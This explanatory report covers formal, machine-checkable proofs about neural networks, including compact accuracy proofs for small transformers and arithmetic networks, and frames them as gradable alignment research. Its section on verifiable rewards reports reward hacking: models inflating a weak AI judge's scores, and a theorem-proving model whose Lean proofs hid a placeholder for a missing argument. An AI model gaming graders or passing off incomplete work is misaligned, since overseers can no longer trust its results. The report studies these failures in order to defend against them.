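# Proofs about neural network behavior as machine-graded alignment research

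## Background: proofs about networks and research that a machine can grade

A proof about neural network behavior is a mathematical argument, written so that a computer can check it, that a trained neural network has some exactly stated property. A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the constants in those steps, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples. After training, the weights no longer change, so the network is a fixed function. A claim about how that function behaves over a range of inputs is true or false, just like a claim about a polynomial, and sometimes a person or a program can prove it.

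Proofs about neural networks are a form of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every case in a stated range. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces formal verification to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved a small factorial program correct, a year after he sketched an early kind of neural network. Verification matters for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, because a machine can check whether a proof is correct without anyone having to judge it.

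### Networks and transformers as functions

Albarghouthi treats a network as a graph in which each node carries out one operation. An affine node multiplies its inputs by constants and adds another constant. An activation node then applies a nonlinear function to the result, most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a node that computes 2x + 1, followed by a ReLU, gives the function max(0, 2x + 1). An affine step and its activation together make up a neuron, and the neurons between input and output are called hidden neurons. A network's steps can be counted before it runs because, unlike most programs, it has no loops whose length is hard to predict.

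The transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) using an operation called attention, which lets each position in the sequence draw on the positions before it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) writes out a small transformer in four lines of algebra. The model turns each token into a vector and adds a second vector for the token's position. Multiplying these vectors by two weight matrices, the query and key matrices, gives a score for every pair of positions. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The model then transforms the vectors with two further matrices, averages them using those weights, and adds the average to the vector already at each position. A last matrix converts the final position's vector into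 one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model predicts the token with the largest logit. Large models stack many such layers and put ReLU-like steps between them. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, but the logits it uses to pick them are a fixed function of the text so far.

### What a theorem about a network states

Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognize a cat or translate a sentence well, and Albarghouthi concludes that proving a network fully correct at such tasks is unrealistic. But people can define narrower properties. For example, small changes to a photograph should not change its label, and a collision-avoidance network for aircraft should advise a right turn when another plane approaches from the left.

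The specification is the exact formal statement of the property, including the inputs it covers. Its commonest form is a pair of conditions: whenever the input satisfies the precondition, the output satisfies the postcondition. Gross and colleagues use a different form, about average performance:

E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b

Here t is an input drawn from a stated distribution, l is its correct label, M is the network, f is a scoring rule and b is a number. If f gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the theorem is that the network's accuracy is at least b.

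### A network with two hidden neurons

Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x + 1)
h₂ = max(0, x)
y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the specification requires y to be at most 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1. Running the network at x = −1, 0 and 1 gives y = 0, 1 and 1. These outputs meet the specification, but infinitely many inputs in the range remain untested.

Interval arithmetic handles all of them at once by passing the whole range through the network. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₁. The ReLU cuts off the negative part of x, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the largest h₂ from the smallest h₁ gives a lower bound on y of 0 − 1 = −1, and subtracting the smallest h₂ from the largest h₁ gives an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property. No single input gives both h₁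 = 2, which requires x = 1, and h₂ = 0, which requires x to be zero or less. Interval arithmetic loses such relations between quantities. Albarghouthi's simplest example is a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but for inputs from 0 to 1 the interval method returns the range −1 to 1.

One remedy is to cut the input range into pieces and bound each piece separately.

| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | y |
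|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

These rows are a certificate, which is data that lets a simple checker confirm a result without trusting its source, whether the cuts came from a program, an AI model or a guess. The checker confirms that the three ranges cover everything from −1 to 1, that each entry follows from the weights by the rules of interval arithmetic, and that no upper end in the last column exceeds 1.5. If the specification had been that y is at most 0.9, no such table could exist, because y = 1 at x = 0. A machine could check this counterexample by running the network once.

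The same rows also give a lower bound on the average output. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, the first row covers half of the cases and the others a quarter each. Weighting the lower end of y in each row by that share gives ½ × 0 + ¼ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0.5 = 0.25, so the average output is at least 0.25. The true average is 0.75. Finer cuts would narrow the gap but make the certificate longer.

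### Three ways to check

A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), in which people write statements and proofs and the program checks every step. In Lean, the user usually starts with the statement as a goal and enters commands that break it into simpler goals until none remain (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024, *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*). A proof for the two-neuron network would take two cases. If x is zero or less, h₂ is 0 and y = x + 1, which is at most 1. If x is zero or more, y = (x + 1) − x = 1. This proves more than the table does, since it finds the exact maximum. Lean then passes the finished proof to its kernel, a small core program. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the kernel is kept small and separate so that others can verify a finished proof without trusting the rest of a large system.

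A solver automates most of the work by deciding whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. To prove that y ≤ 1.5, one gives it the network's equations, the range of x and the negation of the property, y > 1.5. The solver either shows that no input satisfies all of these constraints, which proves the property, or returns a counterexample. Each ReLU is either on or off, so n neurons can give up to 2ⁿ cases. Network verifiers are tools that compute guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs over a region of inputs. They reduce the number of cases by enclosing the possible values in shapes that fit more tightly than intervals, and by splitting into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

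These tools have improved a lot. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list test networks with up to 138 million weights. The same competition includes aircraft networks with only 300 neurons each. Some of the original proofs about these took days, and the organizers now allow 116 seconds. But the size of the largest networks somewhat overstates what the tools can do, because most of the benchmarks concern a small region of inputs, such as slightly altered copies of one image. Even for such small regions, the leading verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems about image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

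Gross and colleagues write a program C that takes a network's weights and returns a number. They then prove by hand a theorem Q, that this number is a valid lower bound on the network's performance for any weights. Running C on a particular network completes the proof for that network. In the two-neuron case, C would fill in the table and return the weighted average of the lower ends, and Q would be the short argument that interval arithmetic never leaves out a value the network can reach. The computation is automatic, but a human has to check Q unless someone writes it out in a proof assistant.

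A fast program can also search for a proof, which a proof assistant then checks. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines networks inside Lean and checks certificates from untrusted outside solvers. Its checker comes with a theorem that if the check succeeds for a given network, property and certificate, then the network has the property. So far, this approach settles fewer problems than unchecked solvers do. Of 30 test problems about handwritten digits, each pairing a network with a property to prove, the best Lean-checked method settled 6, while an outside program reported success on 13 without such a check.

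### The trusted base

A checked proof shows what it appears to show only if the checker, the encoding of the network and the specification are all correct. These three are called the trusted base.

Proof checkers have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a release note from July 28, describes a kernel flaw that let a malicious program get any statement accepted, even a false one. Six days earlier, the developers had fixed another flaw, described in *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports defects in three proof checkers and in several solvers, including the widely used z3. Network verifiers are larger than a proof kernel and harder to inspect, so Ladner and colleagues include test problems with known answers, and others with well-hidden counterexamples, to catch verifiers that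 claim to have proved false statements.

The encoding of a network used in a proof can differ from the network that runs. Most proofs treat weights and outputs as exact real numbers, but computers round them, so a bound proved with no margin may fail when the network runs. George and colleagues add that converting a network from the software that trained it to the format a verifier reads can change its meaning, and the proof is then about a slightly different network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on 912 problems with rounding included, and found that most verdicts were inconclusive and 3% were wrong.

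A proof checker cannot fix a bad specification. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, warns that Lean can check the proof of a statement but not whether the statement is the intended one. A person has to read the statement to check that.

### Verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers of the kind that scored well. For chatbots the reward has often come from a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open language model, replaced that network with a function that simply checks the answer, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Training maximizes

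E[ verify(answer) ] − β · (distance from the starting model)

where verify returns, in the simplest case, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and β sets how strongly training discourages drift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with tests, formal logic and games among the fields where this works, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits the method with the recent progress of reasoning models.

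The quality of the check matters because training also teaches a model to exploit the grader's mistakes. This is called reward hacking, where the measured reward goes up but the real quality of the work does not. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with an AI judge as the grader. The weaker judge agreed with a reference panel of stronger judges on 76–82% of its decisions. Its scores climbed steeply during training, while the panel's rose much less and then leveled off. A judge with 92% agreement reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Yang and colleagues point out that checking a proof in ordinary prose can be daunting for people too, even experienced mathematicians, and language models are good at producing wrong steps that look right.

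Persuasive writing can't change the result of a test suite, but the suite covers only the cases someone thought to include. Tests at x = −1, 0 and 1 would pass the two-neuron network, but they would also pass a network whose output jumps to 5 at x = 0.3. The proof checker would reject any certificate for that second network, because the specification covers every input in the range. Making a proof longer, more confident or better written wouldn't help it pass. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Filan that one reason to want proofs is that they give a powerful optimizer a target it cannot satisfy by cheating.

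That is a little too strong, given the trusted base. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) reports that one theorem-proving model produced Lean proofs that compiled and passed a routine scan but relied on a hidden placeholder for a missing argument. Listing the axioms behind each proof exposed the placeholder. Lean's manual now classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious. It recommends a tool that compares the theorem with a trusted copy, builds the proof in isolation and checks it with several independently written kernels. These remedies are mechanical, and each stays in place once built. No comparable fix exists for a rater who finds a wrong answer convincing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes a sharp fall in agreement with the truth as soon as a reward can no longer be checked mechanically.

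Much alignment research does not seem to supply tasks that can be graded in this way. Judging whether a model is honest, or whether an explanation of its behavior is right, usually takes an expert. One common worry is that automatic checking will therefore speed up research on AI capabilities more than research on alignment. Theorems about trained networks may be an exception. Their proofs can draw on mechanistic interpretability, which works out from a network's weights and activations which algorithm it has learned. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers can turn such an explanation into a formal guarantee that measures how accurate and how simple the explanation is. An AI research assistant could then work on the explanation and receive a grade from a machine. It is still unclear how many worthwhile alignment problems can be posed this way, how large a network the proofs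 can handle, and whether an assistant that earned high grades would have found out anything that makes AI systems safer.

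## Accuracy proofs for a small transformer that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues asked whether anyone can prove something about a transformer's behavior on all of its inputs with far less computation than running it on every one. Their work began the study of such proofs, which are called compact proofs. Because verifying even ordinary software takes a lot of effort, they picked about the simplest transformer that could answer the question. Its task, Max-of-K, is to read K whole numbers and return the largest.

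Slides from a talk about the project, published by the Topos Institute (2024), motivate such proofs with a practical question: if artificial general intelligence arrived tomorrow, could anyone build an automated pipeline for explaining models and trust its output? Gross told Filan that the project started as an attempt to prove things about networks and became a way to measure how good an explanation of a network is. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a stronger guarantee, or both.

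### The task and the network

Most of the experiments use four numbers from 0 to 63, because four is the longest input for which the team could run the exhaustive check. There are 64⁴ such inputs, about 16.8 million. The transformer has one layer, one attention head and no ReLU-like steps. It represents each token as a vector of 32 numbers and has 8,320 weights. In an example from Gross's slides, *Guarantees Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, the model is given 40, 62, 3 and 0 and correctly outputs 62, which gets a logit of 32.6, compared with 16.8 for 61 and 0.6 for 63.

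The team trained 151 copies of this network from different random starting points (seeds), each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. Training took under an hour of processor time. Average accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs is 0.9992, or about 13,000 wrong answers per network.

### The algorithm the network learned

The network's only nonlinear step is the softmax, so its algebra fits on one line:

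logits = softmax(query-key scores) · (output-value circuit) + direct path

The query-key circuit sets how much the last position attends to each of the four tokens. The output-value circuit sets what attending to a token does to the 64 logits. The direct path carries the last token's vector to the output without passing through attention. Each of these is a product of weight matrices, and multiplying them out gives a 64-by-64 table, plus small corrections for position.

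In the query-key table, each row stands for a possible last token and each column for a token it might attend to. The rows are nearly identical, and the entries rise from left to right. Raising a token's value by one raises its score by 1.24 on average, which multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. With a 62 and a 40 in the input, the 62 therefore gets practically all of the attention, but with a 62 and a 61, the 62 gets about 77%.

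In the output-value table, the largest entry of almost every row lies on the diagonal, so attending to a token raises that token's own logit the most. The exceptions, the tokens from 0 to about 6, matter only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of inputs. The network attends far more to larger tokens and copies what it attends to. The order of the tokens hardly matters, and setting the position-dependent part of the scores to zero changed average accuracy only from 0.9992 to 0.9993. The direct path also contributes little.

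### The theorem and the length of its proof

Gross and colleagues apply the template E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b to accuracy, with every input equally likely. In this case b is a fraction of the 64⁴ inputs, and the theorem is that the network returns the largest number on at least that many. The program C computes b from a network's weights, and the argument Q establishes that, for every network M′ of this design,

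C(M′) ≤ accuracy of M′

Q covers all 151 networks and is short even compared with a list of the weights. The team therefore measures the length of a proof by the number of floating-point operations (such as single additions or multiplications) in running C. Tightness is b divided by the true accuracy. Only the time needed to check a proof counts, not the time needed to find it.

Anyone can prove, without looking at the network, that its accuracy is at least 0. This bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but too weak to be useful. The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and counts the right answers. Q is trivial here, because C returns the accuracy itself. The bound is exact, 0.9992 on average, and takes about 2⁴⁷ operations to compute. Gross pointed out to Filan that one could also run the network on half of the inputs and certify an accuracy of about a half.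 A proof that uses an understanding of the network ought to do better than this linear trade-off between computation and the strength of the bound.

Brute force takes about a minute for four numbers, but each extra number multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64. For 20 numbers, the check would need about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which is 2⁷⁰ times as many as were used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020.

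### The cubic proof

The computation needed for the next proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, 64³, and no longer exponentially with the length of the input. Gross told Filan that this step needs only the insight that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token. The proof can put everything else into an error term.

The network is right when every wrong number has a lower logit than the true maximum. For each wrong number, its logit minus the maximum's must therefore be negative. This difference is a sum of contributions from the direct path, the positions and the tokens the network attends to, so C adds up an upper limit for each contribution to get an upper limit for the difference.

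C reads the direct path's contribution from its table. The position contribution is an average weighted by attention, and an average can't exceed its largest term, so C uses the largest term. The token contribution is also a weighted average, but using its largest term would put all of the attention on a wrong token, and the certified accuracy would be 0 for any network. The proof has to use the attention scores that the network actually computes.

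Gross and colleagues do this with what they call pure sequences, which contain the maximum, the last token and copies of at most one other number. In the input (50, 45, 30, 20), for example, 50 is the maximum and 20 is the last token. They prove that, for any given wrong answer, the token contribution for this input lies between those for (50, 45, 45, 20) and (50, 30, 30, 20), so if both pure sequences pass the test, the mixed one does too. A similar argument about swapping tokens deals with order. If positions are ranked by how much attention they attract, the worst arrangement of a pure sequence keeps equal tokens together in that ranking, so C has to try only two arrangements.

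C then goes through every combination of maximum, last token, other number and number of copies. This gives about 179,000 cases instead of 16.8 million inputs. Each case also takes much less computation than a run of the network, because C multiplies out the matrices once and then looks up the entries.

Suppose the maximum is 50, the last token is 20, and two of the other three positions hold smaller numbers. If 45 of the 50 smaller numbers pass the test, C counts 3 × 45² = 6,075 sequences as correct, out of 3 × 50² = 7,500. It counts the other 1,425 as wrong, even those in which only one of the two numbers failed and the network may well be right. C also chooses the most dangerous wrong answer separately for the direct path and for each token, although a real mistake requires a single wrong answer to beat the maximum overall.

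These losses are small. The cubic proof certifies an accuracy of 0.953 on average and takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force. The proof also works for longer inputs. The team trained another 604 networks, and for networks that read 20 numbers, the proof certifies an accuracy of 0.884 in under two minutes.

### The sub-cubic proofs

Gross told Filan that he looked for shorter proofs by first setting a limit on computation, for example an amount that grows only with the square of the vocabulary size. He then asked how much of the variation in each part of the network he could capture within that limit. With 64² cases, C can no longer check every combination of the maximum, the last token and a third number.

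Most of the saving comes from treating many small tokens as one. For each maximum, last token and count of smaller tokens, C receives a gap g and groups all tokens at least g below the maximum. It then constructs a hypothetical token that takes as much attention away from the maximum, and favors a wrong answer as much, as any token in the group. If the network would be right even with this token, it is right for every sequence that uses tokens from the group.

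The learned algorithm explains why small gaps are enough. In the network the team studied most closely, full attention on the maximum usually puts its logit at least 7 above all others, while full attention on a smaller token can favor a wrong answer by about 43. A token one below the maximum gets about a third of the maximum's attention, so it can favor a wrong answer by about 13, which is more than the lead of 7. For a token three below the maximum, that figure falls to 1.1. Most gaps lie between 1 and 5.

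A simple search for the best gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof. But the table of gaps is a certificate that C checks, so the search adds nothing to the length of the proof. C doesn't certify sequences that contain a number inside the gap, which make up about 6.9% of all inputs. Excluding them would still allow a bound of about 0.93, but the actual bound is lower because it also combines worst cases that can't occur together.

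Interval arithmetic has the same weakness, as with the network that adds x to −x. Suppose C has to find the minimum of a sum in which one term is k and the other is −k plus a small variation, with k anywhere from 0 to 10. The sum is always close to 0, but adding the separate minimums gives about −10. To remedy this, the team uses the mean+diff trick, which splits a quantity into its average and its deviation from the average. C combines the average with the other term exactly and takes the worst case only over the small deviation. In these networks, the attention weights and the direct path depend only slightly on the last token, so C averages over last tokens. The trick raises the accuracy certified by the sub-cubic proof from 0.349 to 0.702, and the proof takes about 2²¹ operations with or without it.

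Gross and colleagues also tried to avoid multiplying out the query-key table. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row, and the size of each pattern is called its singular value. In the query-key table, the largest singular value is about 620 times the next. C can therefore compute the main pattern, "larger tokens get more attention", exactly, and only has to bound the effect of the remaining patterns.

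For that limit the team uses a bound on how far two entries in the same row of a matrix product AB can differ:

largest difference in a row of AB ≤ largest over rows r of Σₖ |A_rk| · (largest difference in row k of B)

C can evaluate the right side without computing AB. In the closely studied network, the leftover part actually changes the scores within a row by at most 1.85, while this method gives a bound of 5.67. One step in token value is worth about 7 in the same units, so the bound is loose by less than one step. Average certified accuracy drops only from 0.702 to 0.675. If C applies the method repeatedly and never multiplies any of the four matrices, the bound grows to 97, or about 14 steps, and certified accuracy falls to 0.316. The team regards this build-up of unexplained error as the main obstacle to shorter proofs.

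The researchers found no such shortcut for the output-value table, and every sub-cubic proof still computes the full matrix product for it. They think this is partly because they don't understand how the network copies 64 different tokens through vectors of only 32 numbers.

There are 100 sub-cubic strategies, which combine ten ways of bounding the leftover attention scores, five ways of handling the direct path, and the choice of whether to use the averaging trick. The brute-force and cubic proofs bring the total to 102.

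| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy (mean of 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, no averaging trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
| Main attention pattern exact, leftover bounded by row differences | 2²² | 0.675 |
| Same, with none of the attention matrices multiplied out | 2²¹ | 0.316 |
| Direct path approximated, leftover bounded by singular values alone | 2²¹ | 0.0000034 |

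The last bound is effectively vacuous, since it certifies about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. Its proof takes as much computation as the one that certifies an accuracy of 0.702, so a bad choice of method can waste nearly all of the effort.

### Worst-case ablation

Researchers often test an explanation of a network by ablation, which means replacing the parts that the explanation treats as unimportant and checking whether the behavior survives. Gross and colleagues note in a companion post that the usual replacements are zeros, average values, or values from another, randomly chosen input. A proof amounts to the same test with the worst possible values, which the team calls pessimal ablation. If the network still answers correctly with those values, the explained parts are enough to guarantee the answer.

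The two tests can give very different results. Gross told Filan that replacing the query-key circuit with its main pattern seems, if anything, to improve the network. Judged by ordinary ablation, the leftover part does nothing and the explanation of attention is complete. In the proofs, the same leftover part can reduce the certified accuracy by more than half. Ordinary ablation may miss rare inputs on which the leftover part matters, while pessimal ablation can make an explanation look worse by counting combinations of errors that never happen.

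The leftover part also had some structure, which an ordinary ablation would not have drawn attention to. When the team replaced its entries with random numbers drawn from the same distribution, the largest difference within a row was about 1.31, compared with 1.85 in the real network, a gap of around four standard deviations. The real errors are biggest for large tokens. The team guesses that training doesn't remove them there because large maximums tend to exceed the runner-up by more.

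Filan pointed out that average accuracy is an odd target for anyone worried about rare but serious failures. A bound of 0.953 leaves about 787,000 inputs without a guarantee. But C splits the inputs into groups and bounds the network's worst behavior in each, so it also identifies groups in which no input fails. Gross answered that one can give some groups more weight, or require that no input of a certain kind fails, without changing the proof strategy, although the resulting bounds may be much worse.

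People close to the project disagree about how far worst-case proofs can scale. In *Formal verification heuristic explanations and surprise*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work, called provable guarantees for large networks an unworkable long-term goal. It valued the project as a starting point for alternatives. Gross told Filan in 2025 that he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs. The results for 20 numbers only partly support him, because the inputs were longer but the network was just as shallow.

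### How understanding relates to length and tightness

To test whether shorter proofs contain more understanding, Gross and colleagues measure understanding by unexplained dimensionality, which is roughly how many values one would still have to look up to know the network's behavior if the structure assumed in the proof is right. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 logits for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof needs three 64 × 64 tables and two small ones for position, a total of 12,800 values, or about 2¹⁴. The sub-cubic proofs need 2¹² to 2¹³ values.

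Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter, a pattern the team calls suggestive. Most of the effect comes from the gap between the brute-force proof and the others. Among the sub-cubic proofs, the order can reverse. The proof that certifies 0.675 accuracy has fewer unexplained dimensions than the one that certifies 0.702, but it takes slightly more operations. All of these strategies come from one team working on one task.

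The evidence that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds is more direct, because it holds the proof strategy fixed and varies the network. Some of the 151 networks come closer than others to having a single attention pattern, and the ratio of the first singular value to the second measures how close. For proofs that assume a single pattern, a higher ratio goes with a tighter bound. The clearest trend appears when C bounds the leftover part by its largest singular value:

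b / true accuracy ≈ 0.44 + 0.00020 × (ratio)

An increase of 100 in the ratio adds about two percentage points. The line accounts for 41% of the variation between networks, and 22% to 42% in the networks with longer inputs.

When all the strategies are pooled, the relationship reverses, and more understanding goes with worse bounds. Gross and colleagues recognize this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Strategies that use more understanding usually do so to compress the network further, and compression loses detail. Grading by tightness alone would therefore rank brute force, which involves no understanding, above every other proof. A grade has to be based on both length and tightness.

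The team learned a few things about the networks from the proofs. For example, replacing every row of the direct-path table with the average row barely changes the bound, so the direct path hardly depends on the last token. But the team reports no qualitatively new insight. The proofs also leave out some of what the team had learned by ordinary means. Attention scores rise almost linearly with token value, perhaps the neatest fact about the learned algorithm, but no proof relies on it. The team concludes that an automated search for compact proofs could not be expected to find it.

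### Which parts a machine checked

A computer ran C, a function written with the standard machine learning library PyTorch. The team used no proof assistant for Q, and Gross told Filan that they argued it with pen and paper.

The written arguments vary in detail. The argument for brute force is one line long. The cubic proof has a complete argument of several pages. For the sub-cubic proofs, the theorem that C never overstates the accuracy has only a one-line sketch, which cites earlier lemmas and covers the basic algorithm. Most of the refinements, including the averaging trick and the bound on row differences, have their own short proofs. Gross and colleagues do not include a record of a run of C, and they estimated operation counts using a version of the code that tracks matrix sizes without computing the entries.

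The proofs also leave out rounding error. Including it would require proving one bound on the rounding error in C and another on the network's, then subtracting both from b. The team expects existing methods could do this but left it for later.

The published bounds also fell between the companion post of June 2024 and the final version of the paper in December 2024, from 0.9845 to 0.953 for the cubic proof and from 0.832 to 0.702 for the sub-cubic one, although the networks had the same average accuracy. New code, a different strategy or a corrected argument could each explain the drop. If Q had been written in a proof assistant, readers could be sure that neither pair of figures came from an invalid argument.

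How an AI research assistant's work can be graded depends on which part of the proof it works on. The sub-cubic theorem holds for any table of gaps, so if the assistant found a better table, running C would grade it immediately. But if the assistant invented a new shortcut, it would change C itself, and someone would have to check a new Q before the new bound could be trusted.

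## Accuracy proofs for networks that do modular and group arithmetic

The Max-of-K network has no ReLU neurons, which made it easier to analyze than almost any network in use. Two follow-up papers studied networks that do exact arithmetic and contain a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a layer of ReLU neurons. Other researchers had already published explanations of these networks, but in both cases attempting a proof revealed that the explanations were incomplete.

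### Modular addition

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and return the remainder after division by 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Each transformer has one layer, with all attention weights fixed at ½, so the only nonlinear part is an MLP of 512 neurons. The team trained 151 networks on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs, long enough for each to get every pair right.

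Earlier researchers had worked out most of the algorithm. The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a 59-hour clock. The number a becomes the point (cos ka, sin ka), where k is a multiple of 2π/59 called a frequency. Most networks use three to five frequencies. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point at the angle k(a+b)/2, which is half the required angle. The MLP doubles this angle, and the output layer then gives each candidate answer c a logit proportional to cos(k(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is correct. Researchers had confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every input, but nobody had explained how the MLP does it.

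Yip and colleagues found that nearly every neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has its own angle φ, called its phase. Up to scaling, the neuron computes ReLU(cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)), and its output weights multiply the result by cos(kc + 2φ). The phase in the output weights is almost exactly twice the phase in the input weights, and the phases of different neurons are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with rectangles, one for each neuron. The exact area is

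∫ ReLU(cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c))

with φ running from −π to π. This is the logit that the algorithm needs, so the MLP doubles the angle by numerical integration.

To turn this explanation into a bound, Yip and colleagues limit how far the rectangles' total area can be from the true area. They split ReLU(x) into |x|/2 and x/2. The second part integrates to zero, so only the first needs a bound. Its curve never has a slope steeper than 2, so within a rectangle the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. A program adds up these maximum differences, plus a term for phases that aren't exactly doubled. The slope limit holds for every a, b and c, so one pass through the 512 neurons covers all the inputs, while brute force runs the MLP 3,481 times. The team describes this saving as a growth rate and gives no running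 times.

In the network they studied most closely, the true error is 3% to 5% of the average size of the integral, depending on the frequency, and the proved bound is 48% to 70%. A bound under 100% is non-vacuous, because always guessing zero would give an error of 100%. Of the 151 networks, 100 fit the explanation well enough for the team to compute bounds. These 100 networks use 358 frequencies in total, and the true error is below 10% for 295 of them (82%). For those 295 frequencies, the median bound is 47%, and 99% of the bounds are non-vacuous.

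The bounds are more than ten times as large as the true errors because the proof assumes that the rectangles' errors are all in the same direction. In the real network, overestimates offset underestimates. Gross told Filan that the team doesn't understand how the placement of the rectangles causes this cancellation. The theorem also covers only the main part of the MLP's computation. To prove a network's accuracy, the team would still have to bound the x/2 part and several smaller terms, which they left for later.

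Splitting the ReLU also explained why networks with fixed attention, which were expected to use the "pizza" algorithm, have logits that better fit the rival "clock" algorithm. The pizza algorithm averages two points on a circle, which pulls the result toward the center and should shrink the logits by a factor of |cos(k(a−b)/2)|. With frequency 12, this factor is only about 0.03 for numbers that are 27 apart, so that frequency hardly helps the network find the right answer. The clock algorithm has no shrinking factor, and its formula accounts for 98% of the variation in these networks' logits, compared with 86% for the pizza formula.

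Yip and colleagues found that the |x|/2 part alone follows the pizza formula almost perfectly. The full network differs from the formula because each neuron also has a second, weaker frequency, usually twice the main one. The pizza explanation left out this frequency's contribution, which favors the right answer most strongly where the shrinking factor is close to zero.

### Combining rearrangements

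Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, moved from addition to groups. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone. Their main example, S₅, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives one of 14,400 possible pairs of rearrangements, x and y, and has to return xy, the single rearrangement with the same effect as the two combined. It has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and no attention.

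Two teams had explained these networks differently. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), concluded that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and uses its neurons to multiply the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the setup for *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and concluded that each neuron is tied to a block of rearrangements, for example all those that move the second object to the fourth place. The neuron stays inactive if the answer lies in its block and otherwise raises the logits of every rearrangement outside the block, so the network finds the answer by elimination.

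Wu and colleagues found that the neurons in all of their networks fit both descriptions, but that neither description specifies how the neurons work together. In many of the networks, the weights contain a small set of vectors that every rearrangement shuffles among themselves. In the simplest case for S₅, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, so at least 25 in this case. Since a rearrangement only shuffles the pairs, the sum over all of them depends on x, y and a candidate answer z only through the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ means undoing x. This combination leaves every object in place exactly when z = xy. In an idealized network built this way, the right answer leads by the same margin on all 14,400 inputs, so a single run is enough to measure that margin.

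The proof compares the real network with this ideal. A verifier program takes the weights and a label for each neuron that identifies its vectors. It builds the idealized network from the labels and computes the lead. For each input, it also computes an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. If the lead is larger than this limit, the real network must be right. The certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which this holds. Wrong labels can't push the certified accuracy above the true accuracy, so an AI research assistant could supply the labels, as it could the table of gaps for Max-of-K.

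The team trained 100 networks on S₅, with an average accuracy of 100%.

| Method | Average certified accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Shuffled vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Blocks of rearrangements | 0% | not given |

The bound averages 50.4%, but it is at least 95% for 45 of the networks and close to 0% for about half. The proof is only three times faster than brute force, but its running time grows with the square of the group's size, while brute force's grows with the cube, so the advantage should increase for larger groups.

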